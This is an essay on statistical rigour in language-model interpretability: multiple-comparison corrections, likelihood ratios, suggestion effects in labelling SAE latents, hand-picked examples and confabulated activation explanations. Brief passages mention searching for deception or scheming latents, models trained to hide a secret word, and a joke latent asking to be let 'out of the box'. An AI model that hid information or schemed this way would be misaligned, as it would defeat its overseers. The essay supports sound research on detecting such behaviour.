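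The researchers deliberately left these results uncorrected to show what such an analysis produces. At that threshold one test in twenty passes by luck, so a chart of 200 tests would contain about ten apparent "sentiment" components. The researchers do not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction, and they call this the easy case. The harder case is when a random network passes on real information from its input. Detecting that requires a comparison with randomised systems.

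### Correcting for the size of the search

The simplest correction, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false positive among 73,728 latents, each latent has to pass

0.05 / 73,728 ≈ 0.0000007

or about 7 in 10 million. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, and 73,728 chances of this size add up to 0.05. This argument works whether or not the latents are independent.

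*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies this correction to an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the small language model GPT-2. The researchers tested each latent for a correlation with whether an answer was correct, at a significance threshold of about 2 in a million, and 307 passed. Chance is unlikely to explain that many, but even the strongest was a weak predictor of correctness. It accounted for less than 6% of the variation, while a simple classifier that used the layer's activations as a whole accounted for more than 35%.

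Bonferroni's method also discards real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false results among those that a researcher declares to be discoveries. Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* at which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q

where *q* is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate on average. Everything up to that rank counts as a discovery.

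Their example is a trial that made 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attacks. Nine have p-values below 0.05, but only three are below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05 / 15, or 0.0033. The fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, is for the finding that one treatment reduced deaths. It is above Bonferroni's threshold but below 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013, so the new procedure keeps it. The fifth, 0.0201, is above its limit of 0.0167, and all the later ones are above their limits too.

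This approach suits a search for candidates, where a few false leads are tolerable. Benjamini and Hochberg gave the example of screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory work that follows.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied false discovery control to SAEs using knockoffs, a newer technique. He took the 512 most active latents of an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M and tested which ones carried information about the sentiment of film reviews. For each latent, he generated a synthetic copy with the same pattern of correlations to the other latents but no link of its own to sentiment. He then trained one classifier on the originals and copies together and compared the weight it gave to each. An uninformative latent should get less weight than its copy as often as it gets more, so the number of copies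 that exceed their originals by a given margin estimates how many uninformative originals exceed their copies by the same margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed. At most 11 copies can have exceeded their originals by the required margin, since (1 + 11) / 129 is about 0.09.

The 10% limit on false positives is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 latents may be false positives, although Enkhbayar writes that researchers could now report 10% as the maximum. The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas a latent's activation is often exactly zero. Some of the 383 rejected latents may carry a signal that was too weak to pass, though the paper calls them noise or spurious correlation.

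All these corrections require counting every test that was run. Nobody in 1969 knew how many details the clue hunters had examined and forgotten. Someone who tries four layers, three SAEs and a dozen themes, then corrects only for the 73,728 latents in the dictionary that produced a match, has left out most of the search. Reading top passages by eye doesn't even produce p-values to correct.

Selection can also inflate the measured size of an effect. If a researcher picks the latents with the highest scores and then reports those scores, they will be too high on average, because some of the latents scored high partly by chance. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this error from multiple comparisons. Correcting the threshold does not remove it, but measuring the chosen latents again on data that was not used to choose them does. For the same reason, Bennett and colleagues accept a lenient threshold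 when a researcher uses half the data to choose a brain region and the other half to test it.

### What one match is worth

A p-value describes what happens if only chance is at work. To judge a clue, one also needs to know how likely it would be if the story were true. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

LR = P(clue | story true) / P(clue | story false)

Multiplying the odds of the story before the clue by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

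Individually weak clues can add up. Thirty clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply to 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, which would turn odds of one to a million into roughly one to five. People who defend a theory by pointing to the number of clues are relying on something like this calculation, which is valid if the clues are independent.

But it leaves out the details that didn't match. Suppose that a detail on a Beatles sleeve looks like a clue with probability 0.3 if the band was planting clues, and 0.2 if it wasn't. Each apparent clue then has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5, and each ordinary detail has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875, which counts slightly against the story. A hunter who examines 150 details and finds 30 clues has found exactly the number that chance would supply. Multiplying all 150 ratios gives

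1.5³⁰ × 0.875¹²⁰ ≈ 0.02

which is nearly 50 to 1 against the story. If the hunter keeps the 30 clues and forgets the other 120 details, the same search seems to favour the story by 190,000 to 1.

Multiplying the ratios also gives the wrong result when clues depend on one another, because the ratio for a second clue must be calculated with the first already known. Several Beatles clues relied on the idea that a walrus stands for death. Anyone who already accepted that idea from the black costume learned little more from the supposed Greek translation, and a call to one professor of Greek weakened all of these clues. If thirty clues amount to only three independent ones, each with a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4.

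In the extreme case, one search guided by one story produces all thirty clues. If determined hunters would have found about thirty whether or not anyone had planted any, finding thirty has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Evidence for a feature also counts for less when it shares a source. Ten top passages from near-copies of one web page are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A dozen latents that all seem to concern deceit may be fragments of one broader concept, since SAEs can split concepts. If one person labelled all twelve while looking for signs of a scheming model, the labels also share a source.

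### Flexible readings and fixed predictions

A probability can't be larger than 1, so the likelihood ratio has a ceiling:

LR ≤ 1 / P(clue | story false)

If a hunter would accept only one plate in a thousand as a clue, a matching plate could multiply the odds of the story by up to 1,000. If the hunter would accept one in twenty, the limit is 20. If the hunter can find a meaning in any plate, the limit is 1, and the plate can't support the story at all. Believers changed the Volkswagen clue to let either age count and to give the spare letters a meaning. Each change allowed more plates to match, which made the clue harder to refute but weaker as evidence.

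Researchers can repair labels for latents in the same way. If a "deception" latent is active on a recipe that replaces butter with apple sauce, the researcher could decide that substitution is a mild form of deception and keep the label. After a few such decisions, almost any passage would fit the label, so a new passage that fits would be very weak evidence for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) guards against this by requiring a mechanistic explanation to yield testable predictions.

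A researcher who fixes a prediction before looking at the data can't adjust it to fit the results. For the "deception" latent, a researcher could choose ten new passages that contain lies and ten about crimes without deceit, write down which of them should activate it, and require at least 18 of the 20 predictions to be correct. A label unrelated to the latent, with a 50% chance of being right about each passage, would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. That rate applies to one latent chosen beforehand. If the researcher tested all 73,728 latents in the dictionary this way, about 15 would pass by luck.

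Similarly, Moriarty's friends chose their phrases before searching the albums for them in reverse, and they found no new clues.

Some interpretability researchers now work this way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks before analysing a network with about 104,000 parameters, trained on strings of brackets. McCann argues that a claim which misses such a mark "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The explanation missed its mark for matching the network's behaviour, with an error 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported the miss. The other three marks were nearly worthless on the network from which he had built the explanation because, as he points out, it was bound to pass them. Either the explanation was a copy of the network's own weights, or the predicted and measured quantities were mathematically the same. A prediction that can't fail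 has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the researcher registers it in advance.

If a study's first measure fails, researchers can use held-back data to test a replacement. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied how SAEs represent a category, such as fruit, and its members, such as apple and banana. They had preregistered one measure (put it on record before the analysis), but found that the score depended mostly on how many members a category had. They then developed a replacement on 50 word families, choosing a different version for each of two layers. This kind of flexibility produces false findings, so they fixed the replacement before scoring any of a second set of families. Between the first set and the second, the correlation with their theory's prediction went from −0.681 to −0.605 in one layer and from −0.933 to −0.914 in the other. A correlation that came from a lucky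 choice of measure would probably have shrunk much more.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports using 60% of the data to train the SAEs, 20% to give their latents meanings, and 20% to test those meanings. The researchers linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active. On the test portion, they removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that token in particular. Of 405 strongly linked latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were active about equally often. At the threshold they used, about ten of the 405 would pass by luck, so luck doesn't explain most of the roughly 180 that passed. Still, more than half of the strongly linked latents failed when tested on data that had not been used to choose their meanings.

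### Room to explore

Applying these rules too early could do harm. Nobody can preregister a search for something no one has thought of. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, suggest that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than to other fields, and note that young sciences often begin that way. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and requiring p-values from the first people to use a microscope would have achieved little. It took many decades for that discovery to become a quantitative tool, such as counting white blood cells in cancer research.

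Open-ended search may also be what SAEs do best. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that many other methods can act on a concept the researcher already has in mind but are less equipped to list concepts nobody has named. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which calls for much stricter statistics, exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

The objection is right about looking, but it doesn't settle what researchers may claim afterwards. The statistician John Tukey, who worked on formal corrections for multiple comparisons, knew that scientists often can't plan what they will think of next. He coined the term "exploratory data analysis" for studies that don't try to settle anything. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), Tukey wanted later studies to confirm promising results before anyone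 took them seriously as science. The paper adds that exploratory analysis has not been a path to publication and prestige. Researchers therefore have a reason to present exploratory results as if they had predicted them.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the other half of the distinction, confirmatory research, which starts from hypotheses fixed in advance, often needs new data, and deliberately limits the researcher's freedom to change the analysis. One project can include both kinds of work, as Zhang and colleagues' project did, as long as readers can tell which is which.

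Merin (2026) offers a practical model in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of whether language models hold intermediate results of a calculation that they haven't written down. An appendix table lists the status of every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that Merin froze the thresholds before the run. Later analyses are labelled "post hoc", with a note if Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. Exploratory analyses and pilots have their own labels. The table also shows decisions that an ordinary paper might leave out. One early study scored 0.118, below its pass mark of 0.15. Merin then set the next study's mark at 0.025, and the table records that its word problems passed but would have failed under the old mark.

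Researchers who report an exploratory finding about a latent should call the finding "exploratory" and the latent a "candidate feature". They should also state how many latents, layers and models they searched, which themes would have counted as a success, and whether anyone has tried the label on new text. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) does part of this. It reports searching an SAE with 82,944 latents for patterns connected with writing, calls the analysis exploratory, and treats the latents as "candidate explanatory features".

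The label also has to stay with the finding as it spreads. Another student newspaper reprinted LaBour's story even after he admitted he had imagined it.

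## How a suggested label shapes what is perceived

Counting accidental matches assumes that someone can tell whether an item matches. When the item is a slurred voice or a few dozen short excerpts of text, that judgment depends partly on what the person expects to find. Anyone who had read Tim Harper's September 1969 article knew the words "turn me on, dead man" before playing the record backwards. Similarly, a researcher who hopes to find deception inside a language model has that label in mind before reading any of the excerpts.

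### Listening to reversed speech

In the autumn of 1982, a radio announcer asked John Vokey and Don Read, psychologists at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, how reversed messages in rock music affect listeners. An American pastor, Gary Greenwald, had given a two-day seminar in the city on the danger of such messages. In *Subliminal Messages*, Vokey and Read (1985) point out that campaigners like Greenwald offered the existence of the messages as proof that they affected listeners. They tested the two claims separately with 65 psychology students, using reversed recordings of ordinary sentences, the 23rd Psalm and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

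| What the students judged from reversed speech | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker was a man or a woman | 98.9% | 50% |
| Whether two passages had the same male speaker | 78.5% | 50% |
| Whether the language was English, French or German | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether a given word had been in the sentence | 55.8% | 50% |
| Whether the sentence was a question or a statement | 52.1% | 50% |
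| Whether two sentences had the same meaning | 44.8% | 50% |
| Whether the sentence made sense | 45.2% | 50% |
| Which of five kinds of text it came from | 19.4% | 20% |

The students judged the speaker's sex and the type of sentence from the same recordings at the same time, so poor tapes or bored listeners can't explain the gap between 98.9% and 52.1%. They did no better than chance at sorting lines such as "Jesus loves me, this I know" into the five kinds of text, which were nursery rhymes, Christian, satanic, pornographic and advertising. They were slightly better than chance at recognising single words. On two of the other tests of meaning they were slightly but significantly worse than chance, which is odd but doesn't suggest that they understood the sentences.

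The campaigners were mainly worried about unconscious influence. To test for this, Vokey and Read played reversed sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" and then read out a list of words to spell. After hearing such a sentence forwards, people are more likely to write "reed" than "read", even if they don't remember hearing the word. Hearing it in reverse did not affect their spelling.

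Begg, Needham and Bookbinder (1993), in *Do backward messages unconsciously affect listeners?*, looked for another sign that listeners take in the meaning of reversed speech. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before. Students who had heard statements played forwards showed this tendency when they later read them in print. Students who had heard them in reverse remembered the sounds well enough to tell those recordings from new ones, but they didn't show the tendency, so they had not taken in the meaning.

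### Hearing a phrase once someone names it

None of this explains why Greenwald's audiences heard messages. Vokey and Read suspected that the listeners were constructing them, and cite a 1984 study by Thorne and Himelstein on the role of suggestion in hearing satanic messages on rock records. By listening imaginatively to their own tapes, Vokey and Read found 12 phrases that fitted the sounds, six in the psalm and six in "Jabberwocky". Those in "Jabberwocky" included "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth".

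They then asked the students to listen for one phrase at a time, playing the whole passage again for each. Half of the phrases came from that passage, and half came from the other one and served as controls. The students' answers matched the experimenters' assignments 84.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

After the students had heard the reversed "Jabberwocky" five times in this way, the experimenters named one more phrase that fitted it. Of the 65 students, 54 (83.1%) heard the phrase, and 44 of those 54 (81.5%) said they were hearing it for the first time. They had been listening for other phrases, which probably made this one easier to miss.

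The students mostly rejected the control phrases. Some press reports were therefore wrong to conclude from the experiment that people can hear virtually anything in reversed speech if someone suggests it. A phrase has to fit the sound at some point, and people who have never met can agree about whether it does. But the fit can be accidental. "I saw Satan" fitted the experimenters' reversed reading of Carroll's "Jabberwocky", although nobody had put the phrase there. No amount of agreement among listeners could have revealed that the fit was an accident.

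Some people hear a suggested sound even when nothing in the audio fits it. Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001), in *Another White Christmas*, asked 44 undergraduates to press a button whenever they thought they heard Bing Crosby's "White Christmas" in white noise that did not contain it, and 14 pressed at least once. A single press is a low threshold, and most students never pressed, so this doesn't overturn the result with the control phrases. But it makes a single listener's report weak evidence even that a sound fits its suggested label.

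Suddenly recognizing a word or phrase doesn't show that someone put it there, either. In another experiment, Vokey and Read hid the word "sex" three or four times in each of a set of holiday photographs. None of the students reported noticing it, but they could see it when someone pointed it out. People can also miss an accidental phrase and then hear it once someone suggests it. The moment of recognition is presumably much the same in both cases.

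### How a latent gets its label

An SAE can have millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded where each latent of the model under study was active in ten million tokens of web text. For each latent, they gave a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for a concise description of what the passages had in common. They then gave this label to a scoring model, which used it to make predictions about other passages.

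The predictions can take several forms. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, the oldest of the three, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two. Researchers have also usually run it only on passages where the latent is active, which doesn't test whether the label would predict activity where there is none.

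A label can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the" before the names of rivers, and its label mentions only the word "the". The label would score high on fuzzing, because every correctly marked token is "the", but low on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method for this reason.

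The scorer isn't given information about which passages activated the latent. The inactive passages serve the same purpose as the control phrases in the listening experiment. But the scorer starts from a label and can't propose a better one, so several labels for the same latent might all pass.

The labeller receives only passages that activated the latent and can see which tokens were responsible, so it isn't blind to the activations. Its one advantage over a human researcher is that it doesn't have to know what the research team hopes to find. That advantage disappears when someone looking for latents related to deception scrolls through thousands of finished labels and picks out the promising ones.

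Using human raters doesn't necessarily make the check more independent. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with the ratings of people who read a label next to a passage and chose one of four options, from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But the raters saw the label while judging the passage, much as Greenwald's audiences knew the phrase before he played the tape. The correlation shows that people and language models find the same labels plausible.

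A labelling model's written reasoning on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for latents and neurons, looks much like a clue hunt. The passages were about service and volunteering, and the model already had "extra mile" as a candidate label. It then searched for "other clues" in the list of words that the unit makes more likely in the output, which contained "extra", "kep", "neighboring" and "spur". It accepted "spur" because the word can mean to encourage, rated "neighboring" as less clear, passed over "kep", and kept "extra mile" as its first choice. The label may well be right, since "extra" is good evidence and "mile" followed it directly in one of the passages. But "spur" would have fitted a label about encouragement, cowboys or railways about equally well, and the model didn't treat the words that failed to fit as evidence against its label.

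Different labellers can also describe the same latent very differently. Neuronpedia lists several labels for one latent in the model Qwen3-32B. One is "the impact, the most, the risks". Another, written by a different language model, describes common function words, especially "the" and forms of the verb "to be". The two labels are compatible, since each phrase in the first contains "the". But someone who saw only the first might list the latent among those related to risk.

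The choice of passages matters as much as the choice of labeller. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the most strongly activating passages were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but were less accurate on passages that activated the latent weakly. Labels written from a sample of the whole range covered the weak activations better but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The researchers scored every label on passages from each tenth of the activation range. Testing only on the strongest passages would have hidden the loss of accuracy, because the labels would have been tested on the same kind of text they were written from.

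Even a high score on all these tests is evidence only that a label fits its latent, not that the latent reflects something the network learned in training, since labels for latents from networks with random weights can also score well.

### One neuron with three convincing labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label that seemed to fit a neuron could change with the text used to study it. They treated each of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence as a neuron, and ranked about 625,000 sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated it. Among Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket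 or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

The team then tested how much of this the annotators had imagined. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the space of activations, or sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of the 33 random directions (82%), but in only 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). In another 11 random sets, only one annotator found a pattern, so a person working alone would have found one in about a third of the random sets.

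Because the annotators were blind, these figures suggest that most of the patterns were really there. Otherwise, the annotators would have found as many in the random sets. But they found patterns no more often for neurons than for random directions, so the patterns were no reason to think that a neuron stood for anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of text occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reporting 40 patterns in 25 sets.

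Some of their findings did hold up. For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and words they examined, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

The percentages don't carry over to current work, because BERT is an old model and these were neurons in one layer rather than SAE latents. But current results also depend on the text used. When Paulo and colleagues ran their ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of an SAE's 131,000 latents never became active. With text closer to the model's training data, only 1% were never active.

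### Coffee and coffins

In Llama 3.1 8B, a latent in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that it responds to the token "coff", and so to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Another latent, whose label concerns the word "Morocco", also responds to other words containing "mor". A third, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", responds just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

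The method sometimes works. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" and "espresso" and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese, though it missed specialist terms such as "ristretto". Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences at four levels of closeness to coffee, from quantum physics to a creamy cappuccino, and the latent's activation rose at each level. They chose their examples by hand, so their results show that the method can go wrong but not how often.

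An invented case shows how "references to coffee" could pass an automated test. Suppose that 97 of every 100 passages containing "coff" are about coffee and the other three are about coffins. A labeller that reads 40 of them at random has a 0.97⁴⁰, or 30%, chance of seeing no coffin at all, and otherwise it will probably see just one or two and may treat them as noise. If the labeller reads only the strongest passages, it might never see one. Now give the label a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The scorer gets about 97 of the active ones right, and nearly all of the inactive ones too, since random text rarely mentions coffee. The accuracy is

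(97 + 100) / 200 = 98.5%

although the label is wrong about what the latent responds to. Adding more passages of the same kind would leave the score where it is. To separate "coffee" from "coff", the test needs passages about espresso that never use the word "coffee", and passages about funerals.

The latent may be orderly. A detector for four letters is simpler than a detector for a drink, and the problem here seems to be the label, which someone could rewrite. The "exposure" latent is harder to judge. Ronge and colleagues ask whether it mixes several human concepts or whether the labelling model misdescribed it, and we can't tell from its activations alone.

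### The claim that most neurons have one main meaning

The argument over neurons in the autumn of 2026 depends heavily on such judgements. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the change, but a looser idea of what counts as one job would also raise the figure. Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audits preliminary and does not say who judged the neurons or whether the judges knew the essay's thesis.

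Much of the case rests on what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone could invent a chain of links like this after the fact to connect almost any two things, as believers did when they looked for a culture in which the walrus meant death. But Cammarata watched neurons develop during training, which is better evidence because nobody chose the order in which the links appeared.

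According to an October 2026 article on newsroomamerica.com, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape found in both. The claim is useful because tests could show it to be wrong. If it is right, pictures of V shapes with no cat or car should activate the neuron, and a car photographed so that the V doesn't show should not.

The same article quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, since someone could know the main job of every part of a machine without knowing how the whole machine works.

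Shone and Dunlap, writing for Anthropic in November, made the narrower but similar-sounding claim that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. Their "John" neuron is consistent with this claim even though it serves two unrelated facts. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, which depends less on anyone's impression of a set of passages. Someone or something still had to judge whether two concepts were unrelated, and they don't say in their summary of the finding who or what did this, or whether the judging was blind.

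The clearest case of blind judging comes from Cammarata's colleagues. The judge model that Tigges and colleagues used had only a neuron's description to go on. It reached 95% accuracy on an easy contrast with random text. In a harder task, it used the description to write new passages, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A label unrelated to the neuron would be very unlikely to lead to such passages, but one that was too narrow might, since a page full of the word "coffee" would presumably excite a "coff" neuron strongly.

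They justify simulating only a neuron's strong activations with a result from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a label that fails on them may miss little that matters. But this figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in other models and found that even the largest Gemma 3 had to keep 21.5% of its neurons per token, and the smallest 37.9%. In those models, a label that covers only the top few per cent of activations leaves out a good deal of what the network relies on.

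Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and other researchers who looked for several meanings in a neuron have found them. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that breaks a neuron's activity down into separate conditions and groups them by meaning. Without its refinement step, the system found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. Differences in the instructions may also contribute, because a system that sorts passages into groups will produce groups, and an auditor who looks for a neuron's main function will usually find one.

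A blind experiment could narrow this down. Experimenters would mix sets of passages that activate real neurons with composite sets, each combining the passages of two unrelated neurons. Judges who don't know which sets are composites would then say how many jobs each set shows. If they report one main job for many of the composites, their verdicts on the real neurons are weak evidence of how many jobs those neurons have.

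### Labels, decoys and harder passages

Labellers should write their labels before learning what the team hopes to find. If the team suspects that a latent represents deception, and two labellers who haven't heard this independently write "legal testimony", the team has reason to doubt its suspicion. If it had asked them whether the passages were about deception, both might have said yes, because witnesses sometimes lie. After recording the labels, the team can reveal its hypothesis and ask for a second opinion, keeping the two answers separate.

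Decoys measure how readily a labeller finds patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues got their 14% from sets of random sentences, and nobody could have interpreted the 80% without it. Random passages can also improve the label. The labelling model in *Group-SAE* (2024) receives ten passages that activate a latent and ten random ones, so it can discard any pattern that also appears in ordinary text.

A researcher can also use labels as decoys by swapping them between latents, as Vokey and Read swapped phrases between tapes, and checking whether each latent scores better with its own label than with another's. Paulo and colleagues did this with labels assigned at random. The test is harder when the borrowed labels are close in meaning. For a latent labeled "deception", that label should have to score better than "crime", "secrecy" and "accusation".

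Well-written explanations need this kind of checking as much as short labels do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a paragraph and another to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. The second model receives only the paragraph, so it is a blind reader of sorts. But the two models train together, and the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The researchers found the results plausible and informative but still checked their case studies with other interpretability techniques.

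The passages for scoring should come from a collection that the labeller never used, and should include weak activations as well as strong ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate problems that haven't yet appeared in use. Such problems are likely to involve unusual prompts, which are rare in standard collections of web text. Some of the passages should also come from a person who has read the label and tried to find cases where it fails. One paragraph about a funeral would have been enough to show that the label "references to coffee" was wrong.

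## How invented and hand-picked evidence joins the record

The coffee label was wrong, but it was based on real passages, so anyone could go back and test it. LaBour simply made up William Campbell, Paul's supposed double. Three weeks later, a North Carolina student newspaper reprinted the story, and someone who had seen both papers could have counted two reports of a double. The reprint adds no evidence that Campbell existed, because an editor who copies an article will print the same name whether or not the man is real, which makes the copy's likelihood ratio 1.

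A real detail can mislead in a similar way if someone chose it because it was striking. Copies of it don't show how many duller details that person passed over.

Invented and hand-picked evidence can both enter the record without anyone being dishonest. Researchers illustrate their papers with their best examples. They also use language models to describe activations in fluent English, and these descriptions often contain details that were never in the text that produced the activations.

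### Examples chosen to impress

A paper has room for perhaps ten latents from a dictionary of 73,728. If only 1% of the dictionary's latents had a clear pattern, the researchers would still have 737 to choose from, and their ten would look as good as if 90% were clear. Such examples prove that clear latents exist, but not how common they are.

Researchers can fairly reply that they use a showcase to explain a method. Someone who has never seen a description of an activation would learn little from a random one, which might be garbled or only about a comma. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the excerpts at the start of their paper "curated" and say that their case studies are meant to familiarise readers with the method. They measure errors separately. A field guide to birds similarly prints a clear photograph of each species, and readers don't take the photograph as a sign of how often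 they will see the bird.

Readers go wrong when they treat hand-picked examples as a representative sample. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a simple step. It shows four "hand-selected" explanations of model behaviour and links to 20 randomly selected ones in the caption. SAE researchers have also made fun of their own showcases, in an April Fools' post about a latent whose activations spelled out "let me out of the box" in Morse code.

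### Two tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and guessing the words just before or after an activation. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The word was not in the text, so the oracle couldn't have copied it. But the oracle was wrong the other 79% of the time, and the paper warns that oracles often answer when they have little to go on, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

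A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. This is the pair of models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic: the verbalizer writes a paragraph about an activation h, and the reconstructor turns it back into an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

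where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

Before this training starts, the verbalizer has to learn to write sensible paragraphs. To teach it, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore learns its style and some of its assumptions from another model's guesses.

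### How much of a description is invented

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a singer that includes the words "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two look like distorted traces of "Grizzell", but a reader without the source text couldn't tell which parts of the explanation to trust.

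To measure this, Lek and colleagues had a judge model split explanations into claims and compare each one with the source text. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's ordinary descriptions, and another on descriptions in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. Both then went through the same reconstruction training.

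| NLA | Variance explained | Claims that fit the source text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 64% about themes, 28% about named entities, 24% about details |
| Four released by Anthropic for open models | 75–80% | 7–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, started on ordinary descriptions | 70% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, started on false descriptions | 68% | 0.7% |

The judges and scoring rules differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the last two rows come from the same study, and they show that an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well when hardly any sentences in its explanations are true. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when told to lie, and the passage about that word seems to matter most for reconstruction.

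Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

An invented description can survive because it helps identify the thing it describes. A postman can deliver a letter addressed to "the haunted house on Mill Lane" even if the house isn't haunted. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar argument about reconstruction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that it tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, which an inaccurate description can do.

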